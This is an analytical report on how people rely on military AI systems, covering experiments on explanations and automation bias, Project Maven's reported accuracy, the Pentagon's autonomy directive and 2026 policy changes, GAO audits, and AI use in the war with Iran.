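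Overall accuracy can rise even when people reject less of a system's wrong advice. Suppose an analyst initially disagrees with a target-recognition system on 40 vehicles, and the system is right on 30 of them. Without explanations, the analyst accepts 60% of the right advice and rejects 80% of the wrong advice, which gives 18 + 8 = 26 correct answers. With explanations, the analyst accepts 80% of the right advice but rejects only 40% of the wrong advice, which gives 24 + 4 = 28 correct answers, even though the analyst now catches half as many of the system's errors.

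Now suppose the army moves the system to a new region, where it is right in only 20 of 40 disagreements. If the analyst's habits stay the same, there will be 28 correct answers without explanations and 24 with them. If q is the share of disagreements in which the system is right, the explanations change the analyst's accuracy in those cases by

0.2q − 0.4(1 − q)

which is positive only when q is above two-thirds. An explanation that mainly makes people more agreeable can therefore do well in a trial of an accurate system and cause harm after a distribution shift.

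### Why reported trust is a poor substitute

Asking people whether they trust a system or find its explanations useful is much easier, but an analyst might report the same high trust in both regions of the example. People's opinions of explanations also often don't match how they use them.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors each chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients. Depending on the patient, they saw no extra information, the doses that other doctors had prescribed, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with a simple explanation. The AI's suggestions strongly influenced the doses, and adding the explanation didn't increase that influence. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations had influenced them.

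*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment that varied how correct explanations were and asked participants to use them to predict a simulated AI's decisions. Participants' own ratings matched their success only when the explanations were fully correct, so the ratings were least informative when the explanations contained errors. Some people predicted the decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did well above chance, so a correct explanation doesn't guarantee that people understand it.

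### Heat maps that helped

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from two experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In the first, workers at a Siemens factory each inspected 200 pictures of electronic products for defects. In the second, 113 American radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from the AI, and about half, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the image areas that influenced it. Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faulty and sound items.

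| | Factory workers | Radiologists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 95.6% | 82.2% |
| Accuracy with the score | 88.6% | 79.1% |
| Accuracy with the score and heat map | 96.3% | 83.8% |
| Right advice followed, score only | 93.5% | 72.4% |
| Right advice followed, with heat map | 98.6% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice rejected, score only | 86.4% | 57.7% |
| Wrong advice rejected, with heat map | 96.9% | 50.8% |

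With the heat maps, the factory workers followed more of the right advice and rejected more of the wrong advice, which is what advocates of explanation hope for. The heat maps didn't slow the workers down, as they took about five seconds per picture with or without them.

The radiologists also became more accurate with the heat maps, but they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes. The share of lesions they found stayed at 90.4%, so all the improvement came from healthy X-rays. The table's figures imply that the share of these they correctly judged to be healthy rose from about 68% to 77%.

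Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. With heat maps, the radiologists followed right advice 9.7 percentage points more often and rejected wrong advice 6.9 points less often. If the AI is right 80% of the time, these changes raise ordinary accuracy by more than six points. If it is right only 25% of the time, as the Air Force's experimental targeting model was on data from an unfamiliar sensor, they lower accuracy by almost three points. Radiologists would probably change their habits, but only after discovering that the AI had become so inaccurate.

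Senoner and colleagues didn't record a first answer before showing the advice, so their rates include cases in which people would have agreed with the AI anyway. Because they assigned people to the two groups at random, the comparison between the groups is still fair. They also didn't test a plain box drawn around the suspicious area, so some or all of the heat map's benefit may have come from showing people where to look rather than from revealing the AI's reasons.

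### Explanations that made people agree

Bansal and colleagues suspected that many earlier successes had come from testing people with an AI much better than they were. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. In such a test, anything that makes people follow the AI more often will improve their accuracy, and using the AI alone would improve accuracy further.

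The researchers therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. In two tasks, participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and in the third they answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw highlighted words or, for the logic questions, written reasons.

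People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone in every condition. But explanations gave no significant improvement over showing the AI's confidence. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Explaining only the AI's preferred answer when it was confident, and the alternative as well when it wasn't, didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

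Longer explanations may not improve how people use AI advice. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports an experiment in which people making decisions with AI advice also saw analyses from a language model. The analyses made no significant difference to people's accuracy or to how much they relied on the AI, whether they were shown all at once or one after another.

A likely reason heat maps did so well in the factory is that the workers could check what the maps showed. Each worker also had a picture of a faultless product, and could look at the highlighted spot in both pictures to see whether a component was missing. For Bansal's participants, highlighted words in a beer review only pointed to text they could already read, and a well-written reason for a wrong answer to a logic question could be persuasive in itself. A weaker baseline doesn't explain the factory result, because both the workers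 and Bansal's participants had a score or confidence figure for comparison.

Expertise probably helps, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists were experts and still accepted more wrong advice. A heat map can direct a radiologist to a faint shadow without showing whether the shadow is a lesion. In military images, a heat map will sometimes lead an analyst to a clearly visible gun barrel, which lets the analyst confirm the label independently. At other times it will lead to a dark blur under a tree, and the analyst may be able only to trust the machine's label.

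### What pooled results add

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / typical spread of scores

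People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Showing the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. In one set of experiments with the same design, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. For identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, human review will catch errors less effectively as recognition software becomes more accurate than the analysts who check it, unless the analysts have information the software lacks.

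Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same experiments and offered another reason for the disappointing average. Most participants never found out whether their answers were right, so they could not learn when the AI was reliable. In experiments with explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.3).

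The second estimate comes from only 24 results, and its uncertainty range includes zero. None of the experiments compared the same task with and without feedback, so something else about them may explain the difference. An effect of feedback is still plausible, though, which is discouraging for targeting. An analyst may never learn what was hidden under a tree, whereas a radiologist can often learn from a later scan or biopsy whether a shadow was a tumour.

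A more recent analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), gives explanations somewhat more support. It used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, such as language models. As before, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). This time, however, the gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations.

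That isn't strong evidence that the explanations caused the gains, because the comparison is between experiments with different tasks and participants. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons they ran. The gain over people working alone can also be larger because people follow a good AI's advice more often, which is the problem Bansal and colleagues identified.

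### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

Experiments on security tasks have mostly studied advice given without explanations. They test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other available information shows it is wrong, and for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

The largest experiment, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided from the shape of a plane's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds without a time limit, they had ten rounds with either ten or seven seconds to answer and some of the plane's features hidden.

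After most answers, participants received advice and could change their answers. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst. Researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was either right or wrong. These combinations made eight conditions, and a ninth had no advice.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching peaked at 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. People who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

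Switching is the right thing to do when the advice is right and the first answer was wrong, so it isn't the same as automation bias. The curve shows how willing people were to defer, and only indirectly how well they judged the advice. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would give 2.5, so many had little reason to prefer their own judgment, unlike a trained aircraft spotter.

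Horowitz and Kahn came closer to measuring appropriate reliance by counting how often people who had done badly in practice switched from wrong to right or from right to wrong. About 50% of these switches were improvements among people with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% among those with more. This suggests that knowing about AI may help people judge its advice as well as make them more cautious, though people with that background may differ in other ways.

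### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They describe the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

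In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Among only the trials with wrong advice, and after adjusting for differences such as age and AI background, the figures were 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets were much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52%, but the gap remained after adjusting for this too. The experiment can't show that military training caused the gap, because cadets differ from other students in many ways and the public had taken the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

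Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. This is probably a mistake, because they count anyone who kept their answer after correct advice as having rejected it. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so the design should produce about 524 easier trials with AI advice. The paper counts 516, nearly all of them. In many of these, the cadet must already have been right and the AI agreed, which is not evidence of aversion.

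The cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when researchers told them the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but it did not help the cadets here because the researchers had set whether the advice was right separately from the description. An army that overstates how well it has tested a system could mislead its most careful users.

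Real systems may produce more automation bias than these figures suggest. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people miss more errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. Someone who has seen a system identify 500 vehicles correctly in a row may check the next one less carefully.

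Very few published experiments from 2025 and 2026 test explanations on serving personnel who must identify targets under time pressure. The West Point experiment comes close in its task and time limits, but it tested cadets and gave them no explanations. The Siemens workers were as fast and had heat maps, but they examined circuit boards, not camouflaged targets. Neither experiment shows how heat maps would affect serving soldiers who have seven seconds to identify a partly hidden vehicle.

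### Swedish officers and a planning assistant

The Swedish Defence Research Agency had military users try a language model for planning, a slower kind of work, in two studies with 71 participants in total. According to Nordic Defence Sector, the first was at a training programme for specialist officers in Halmstad and the second was during an army tactics course in Skövde. Many officers began with high expectations, some of which the tool met. Several found it a useful sounding board for ideas, but participants found it hard to write instructions that got good answers.

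The agency concluded that language models can already support tactical planning, especially at higher levels of command, where staffs have more text to read. The officers' reports are reasonable evidence that the tool saves effort in searching, but they don't show how often the officers accepted a wrong answer they could have caught.

That gap is serious because many of the officers felt that checking took too long. Linking each statement in a summary to the paragraph of the order it came from might help, much as the picture of a faultless product probably helped the factory workers. Researchers could test this by putting known errors into the summaries and counting how many errors officers find with and without the links.

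## Field trials, fielding rules and audits

Armed forces usually test a new system in two ways before they rely on it. In developmental testing, engineers check whether it meets its specification, for example whether a drone's software finds 90% of the tanks on a range. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use it in conditions like those of war, with bad weather, little time and an opposing force that tries to defeat it. A system can pass the first test and fail the second because soldiers find it too slow or trust it when they shouldn't.

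Operational tests could provide evidence about real users with real equipment, which benchmarks and experiments on factory workers can't. But armed forces publish few results from these tests, and what they publish is often only one or two percentages.

### Maven against soldiers

A week after Project Maven's combat trials began, its algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to an early Defense One report repeated in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The programme has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a platform built mainly by the American company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

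The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did much to develop the platform in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which progressed from simulation to live fire at practice targets. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* presents the series as a rare success in which soldiers and technology companies improved the software together. Such exercises are a good way to learn what users need, but a weaker way to test a system, because the people judging it also helped to build it and the practice targets do not move.

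The best-known accuracy figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. As Nordot repeats them, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, and Maven's figure fell to 30% in snow. War on the Rocks, an American security commentary site, attributes the 84% and 60% to evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps and calls them the most recent public test data. The figures are now two years old, so Maven may since have matched or overtaken soldiers.

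The early 80% figure for Maven covered people, vehicles and buildings, while the later one covered tanks in several types of imagery, so the two figures don't show that Maven became worse. Its drop in performance in snow is better evidence of a weakness, and it fits the steep drops in new scenes on the radar benchmark ATRNet-STAR. But without a figure for how well soldiers identify tanks in snow, nobody can tell how much of the drop was due to Maven and how much to snow making tanks hard to see. The published figures also leave out false alarms and the number of images.

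How much a 60% system helps depends on how soldiers use it. Suppose both figures are the share of tanks found, and soldiers and software miss tanks independently of each other.

| How the staff works | Share of tanks found |
|---|---:|
| Maven alone | 60% |
| Soldiers alone | 84% |
| Soldiers check only what Maven flags | 50% |
| Staff count a tank if either soldiers or Maven find it | 94% |

The 50% figure is probably too low, since soldiers will recognise more tanks when they check marked spots than when they search whole images. But it can't rise above 60%, or 30% in snow, because soldiers who check only marked spots won't see the tanks that Maven missed. Reaching 94% requires soldiers to search all of every image themselves, which saves no time.

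Time pressure pushes staff towards checking only the targets the software flags. War on the Rocks reports that intelligence officials aim to make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour with Maven. One person working alone would have 3.6 seconds for each decision, and each member of a team of 20 would have 72 seconds. A useful trial would have the same soldiers work at that pace with and without the software, and would measure missed targets and false alarms.

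### An AI pilot and an AI planner

DARPA has tested AI flight control in the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. Between December 2022 and September 2023, AI software flew the aircraft on 21 test flights, which included close manoeuvring against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA said the safety pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take over during the dogfights, but it didn't publish who won.

The trial showed that a learned controller can fly a real jet close to another one, which simulation alone couldn't establish. It provides little evidence of how rarely the controller fails. Even if all 21 flights had passed without an intervention, the 95% upper bound on the rate of interventions would be about 13% per flight. Engineers also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme, so the flights didn't all test the same system. The AI pilots didn't fire weapons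 or decide whether an unknown aircraft was hostile, the tasks that would pose most of the danger to civilians.

The US Air Force has tested AI-generated battle options in a series of experiments called DASH, in which teams of officers and commercial software work on simulated battle-management problems. After the third experiment, in 2025, the Air Force reported that the software made recommendations up to 90% faster than people, who took about 19 minutes. The Air Force judged 97% of the best software's options to be viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the options people produced.

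This striking result compares the best software with people in general, and picking the winner after the event makes that software look better than it is. The Air Force would get a fairer figure by choosing the best product in one experiment and scoring it in the next. The software's performance also seems to have varied. Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force said that in an earlier experiment that year, the software produced options quickly, but not all of them were completely viable.

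A valid option can still be a bad one. The experiment had no enemy who had studied the software, and no one carried out the plans in the field. It also didn't show whether officers would notice the three unworkable options in every hundred. After seeing 97 workable ones, they might well stop checking, as people tend to do when automation is consistently accurate.

### What the Pentagon requires before fielding a weapon

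The main U.S. rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Its definition of an autonomous weapon is close to the ICRC's. Designers must make sure that the people in charge of such a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve each strike, because a commander who decides where, when and against what to release the weapon may already have exercised enough judgment.

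Suppose the Army wants a drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself. Three senior officials must approve it before formal development. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that the Army has a plan for realistic tests. Three senior officials must approve it again before the Army fields it. By then the Army must have trained the drone's operators, completed a legal review, set up monitoring for changes in the drone's surroundings and data, and tested the drone under realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures.

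A new version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or likely countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. This is a sensible response to distribution shift, since a drone approved for desert warfare would presumably need a new review before the Army used it in cities. But the directive also expects testers to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the software on new data, and somebody has to decide when retraining makes an algorithm substantially different. Smaller changes still require testing but not the senior officials' approval, so an army that retrains every week will be tempted to call each change small.

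The directive requires "sufficient confidence" but gives no number. It assigns the Pentagon's research chief to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Without a public threshold, outsiders can't tell whether sufficient confidence means 300 successful trials or 30,000.

The directive requires only modest explanation. Technologies and data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that suits the possible consequences of failure. A programme might meet this requirement if its engineers can explain how they trained the network and on which data, even if nobody can explain why it labelled one vehicle a tank. Operators must have an interface they can readily understand, with clear feedback on what the system is doing. That feedback could show that a drone has locked on to something without showing why.

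Weapons can also avoid the senior reviews in several ways. Some weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles are exempt if an operator supervises them and they attack only objects, not people. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. The largest exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator selects the target. A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if its software finds possible targets, ranks them and shows them to the operator. The same tank detector would therefore need senior review in a drone that selects its own targets, but not in one whose operator selects them. That makes sense only if the operator can catch the detector's mistakes, and experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that operators always will.

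Software that isn't part of a weapon falls outside the directive, so a platform that recommends 1,000 targets may face less scrutiny under it than a single drone. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would similarly extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, called that a "big change".

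The directive does not ban any particular weapon. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that advocates and experts found the new version helpful because it clarified the process without adding major limits on development. There is no public information on whether the process has ever stopped a weapon. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on reviews of particular systems. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming.

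### New orders in 2026

A wider set of American principles covers decision-support software as well as weapons. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, which say its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In 2021 it added six "responsible AI" tenets for applying them, covering areas such as oversight, testing, monitoring and staff training. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, points out that the tenets come from a memo rather than a binding instruction.

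In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy that prioritized speed. War on the Rocks reports that it called for the department to adopt new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board with the power to waive testing, contracting and hiring rules that aren't written into law. It changed the meaning of responsible AI too. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

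Thirty days is very little time to test a planning model. Even if the model did well in its developer's tests, the army's documents, users and tasks would be new to it. A month may be enough to test whether it summarises routine orders well, but it is too short to learn how staff behave after six months of use, when they have stopped checking most of its answers.

In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. The document isn't public, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and its report appears in The Straits Times as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The doctrine describes current systems in which people initiate actions, and future systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor. It says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical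 guidelines, but doesn't supply them.

Monitoring strikes is harder than initiating them. If an analyst must approve each strike, a tired or distracted analyst who does nothing leaves the target alone, but if the software acts unless someone intervenes, the same lapse lets the strike go ahead. A trial of the first arrangement wouldn't show how often this second kind of error happens.

On June 5 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It also calls for them to assure that the technology is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Its definition of robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended conditions, which is more than the highest technology readiness level requires. The memorandum doesn't mention explainability, and an opaque network could meet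 all four requirements if it worked well and people could direct and stop it.

War on the Rocks writes that the memorandum required new models to enter service within a month. The public text contains no such deadline, so the 30-day target seems to come only from the January strategy. The same commentary complains that the memorandum named no office to take charge of assurance. That is mostly fair. The memorandum gives the secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard testing methods, but it doesn't specify who will run the tests or pay for them.

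The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth with concerns about a hurried revision and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited human judgment (Gallego, 2026). The 90 days ended on September 3. As of early December there was no public sign of a revised directive, and the 2023 version appears to be the latest published. An unpublished revision may exist, since the Pentagon changed its targeting doctrine without announcing the change.

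### Explanation in British and NATO rules

Britain's main rulebook for military AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It applies five ethical principles that the ministry had adopted two years earlier. One of them, understanding, requires relevant people to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and designers to make the means of understanding an explicit part of the system. The rulebook also makes named senior officers responsible for ensuring their organisations follow the principles.

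In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI, including one called "explainability and traceability". Under this principle, AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, with the help of review methods, sources and procedures. Member states themselves have to turn that into requirements for particular systems.

Britain's wording comes closest to requiring explanations of individual results, because it mentions outputs. The American directive refers to technologies and data sources, and NATO's principle refers to applications as a whole. All three leave people to judge what is appropriate, and none sets a test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Suppose a supplier adds a heat map to a tank detector, and the map fails the randomisation test because it stays much the same after engineers scramble the network. A reviewer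 who didn't know about that test might still accept the map as a means of understanding.

The rules are vague because a mechanic, a pilot and a lawyer need different explanations, and a fixed rule could force armies to use a method that soon becomes obsolete. Rules could still apply as technology changes if they required evidence that an explanation helps its users, rather than prescribing a method. For instance, the supplier might have to show that operators with the explanation catch more of the system's errors than operators without it.

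### Ten projects out of 378

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, examined how well the Pentagon was following its own principles. The department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February. GAO surveyed ten of them, from ten parts of the department, including automatic target recognition and software agents. KJZZ gives the main results:

- Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use.
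- Four said that their project's requirements weren't aligned with the responsible-AI tenets.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

GAO did not choose the ten projects at random, so the results cannot be extrapolated to all 378. Even a random sample of ten would have left great uncertainty. If six of the ten had given a positive answer, the 95% confidence interval for the share across the whole department would run from about 26% to 88%. If three had, it would run from about 7% to 65%.

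The six projects with identified risks aren't necessarily the worst. Every weapon carries some risk, and finding one shows that the team looked. The other four projects might have safer systems, or their teams might have looked less carefully. It would be more useful to know what each team did about the risks it found.

The answers about requirements and monitoring are more worrying, although some of the projects were at an early stage. Developers usually build to the written requirements, and testers check the result against them. If nobody has written down that a target recogniser must cope with snow, a contractor can deliver one that doesn't and still meet the contract. Monitoring matters because a network's accuracy can fall even if the network doesn't change. An official who doesn't know whether a system will be monitored may work on another part of the project, but somebody should know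 if the system is close to fielding.

Most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, as ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* also reports. The survey found gaps in real projects, including types relevant to lethal decisions. It doesn't show how common such gaps are or whether any of the ten systems works badly, because GAO asked officials about their procedures and didn't measure accuracy.

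GAO's counts provide firmer evidence about the department as a whole. In 2022 the Pentagon set itself 64 tasks for putting responsible AI into practice, and Military Times reports that 29 were still incomplete in April 2026. The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts as of February and told GAO it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council where officials were supposed to solve shared problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they faced during that time.

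The number of unfinished tasks is a crude measure, since the tasks vary in importance and finishing a document may change little. But the delays are long-standing. In 2024 DoD OIG, the Pentagon's inspector general, found that the department's AI office was overdue with both its AI policy and a plan for carrying out its strategy. An earlier GAO recommendation that the Pentagon set a timeline for working out who belongs to its AI workforce was still open in September 2025.

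The Pentagon accepted both recommendations in the new audit, to give the council a formal charter and to address the office's staff shortage. A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had done neither by October 22. That was only eight days after the audit came out, too soon to tell much about whether the Pentagon will follow through.

### Fewer people to run the tests

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic testing of major weapons, independently of the people who buy them. Under Directive 3000.09, it also sets standards for testing autonomous weapons and for collecting data after fielding. War on the Rocks reports that Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half in May 2025 and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

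Hegseth's memorandum that month limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He presented the cut as a way to remove duplicated work. If other testers were doing the same work, a smaller office might lose little, but the cut would still be badly timed for AI, because general-purpose models need new methods of testing and new versions arrive every few months. Programmes the office drops may still be tested, since the armed services do much of their own testing, but they lose a check by people with no stake in the result.

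The same commentary reports that the Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has made no statement about their status. This claim has less support than the one about the staff cut, since outsiders can't distinguish a demonstration that never happened from one held in secret. Either way, the public has no results from these projects to test the argument that faster adoption is working.

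War on the Rocks also says the Pentagon relies on benchmarks that suppliers provide. A supplier may report the results honestly but still choose tasks on which its model does well. The buyer needs its own test set, which the supplier hasn't seen and which uses the buyer's maps, sensors and abbreviations. The 2026 defence act, which the research institute LawAI has examined, requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. A framework could make results comparable if there are enough people to run the assessments.

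### The case for speed

Hegseth argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". The argument deserves serious attention, because testing for too long also gets people killed, as when soldiers have no working defence against drones. Drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times on Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Hegseth said war is changing faster than the process that supports it. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to begin initial operations by October 1, 2027.

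Long tests can also produce outdated results. If an enemy changes its camouflage every month, a six-month trial measures performance against camouflage the enemy no longer uses. An army might then learn more from some early, closely monitored use in the field than from another round of tests on the range.

Whether a test is worth the delay depends on a few quantities. Let B be the harm the system would prevent each month and T the number of months the test takes. Let q be the probability of a serious hidden fault, d the chance that the test finds it, and H the harm it would otherwise cause before anyone noticed. If developers can fix the fault quickly, the test is worthwhile when

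q × d × H > T × B

Cutting test staff can make the argument for fielding a system quickly look stronger, even though the system is no safer. For example, suppose a system would save two lives a month and a test takes three months, so the delay leads to six deaths. If there is a 10% chance of a fault that would kill 100 people, and the test has an 80% chance of finding it, testing prevents eight deaths on average. Now suppose the army loses half its testers, so the test takes four months and has only a 50% chance of finding the fault. Testing then prevents five deaths on average, but the delay leads to eight, so skipping the test becomes the better choice.

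The formula also doesn't show who bears the harm. Faster fielding mainly protects an army's own soldiers, while a target recogniser's undetected errors may mainly harm civilians in another country. B is also often as uncertain as q. Someone who says that delay leads to deaths should have some evidence that the system saves lives, and that evidence usually has to come from a trial.

Under a memorandum meant to speed up approval of defences against drones, officials must treat delay as an operational risk, reuse earlier test data for comparable decisions, and record their reasons if they refuse a request. They may give temporary or conditional approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints the Pentagon's announcement, which uses the Trump administration's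 name for the department.

Much of this is reasonable, since repeating a safety test on an identical machine for the same use wastes time, and a temporary approval lets an army limit a system to one base while it collects more data. The word "comparable" is the weak point for deep learning. A jammer that worked at one airfield will probably work at the next, but a network that told drones from birds over a desert may do much worse over a harbour full of gulls. The announcement also mentions no duty to record reasons for accepting old data, so an official who doubts the data has more paperwork than one who accepts it.

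The case for rapid fielding is strongest for defences like these, which stop incoming drones and can be kept away from people. It is much weaker for software that nominates targets in a city, where a wrong answer can kill the people nearby and a few weeks of delay may do little harm. Even some commanders who want the technology urge caution. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that troops have to be "very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force, as AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports.

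## What use in combat has shown

Combat records could make up for some weaknesses of benchmarks and exercises, because the opponents and consequences are real. Most of the public evidence comes from the American campaign against Iran, Israel's war in Gaza, and the war between Russia and Ukraine. Governments, manufacturers or unnamed officials supplied nearly all of it, so it matters who made each claim and whether anyone else could check it.

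### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28, 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By April 8, the White House put the total at more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). That averages about 340 a day.

On March 11 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that staff in the war were using AI tools to sift vast amounts of data in seconds. A day later Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference that Maven combines radar, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, then suggests which unit should strike a target and how. Neither official said how often the software was wrong. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance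 in the war.

The claim about Maven and 1,000 targets has grown as it has been retold. The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Decoder's summary. The Post relied on three people familiar with the system, according to an extract on the website OODA Loop. CSIS writes that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets. War on the Rocks reports that Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000. But Maven can help with a strike on a site that human analysts listed years earlier, so the number of strikes doesn't show how many targets the software found.

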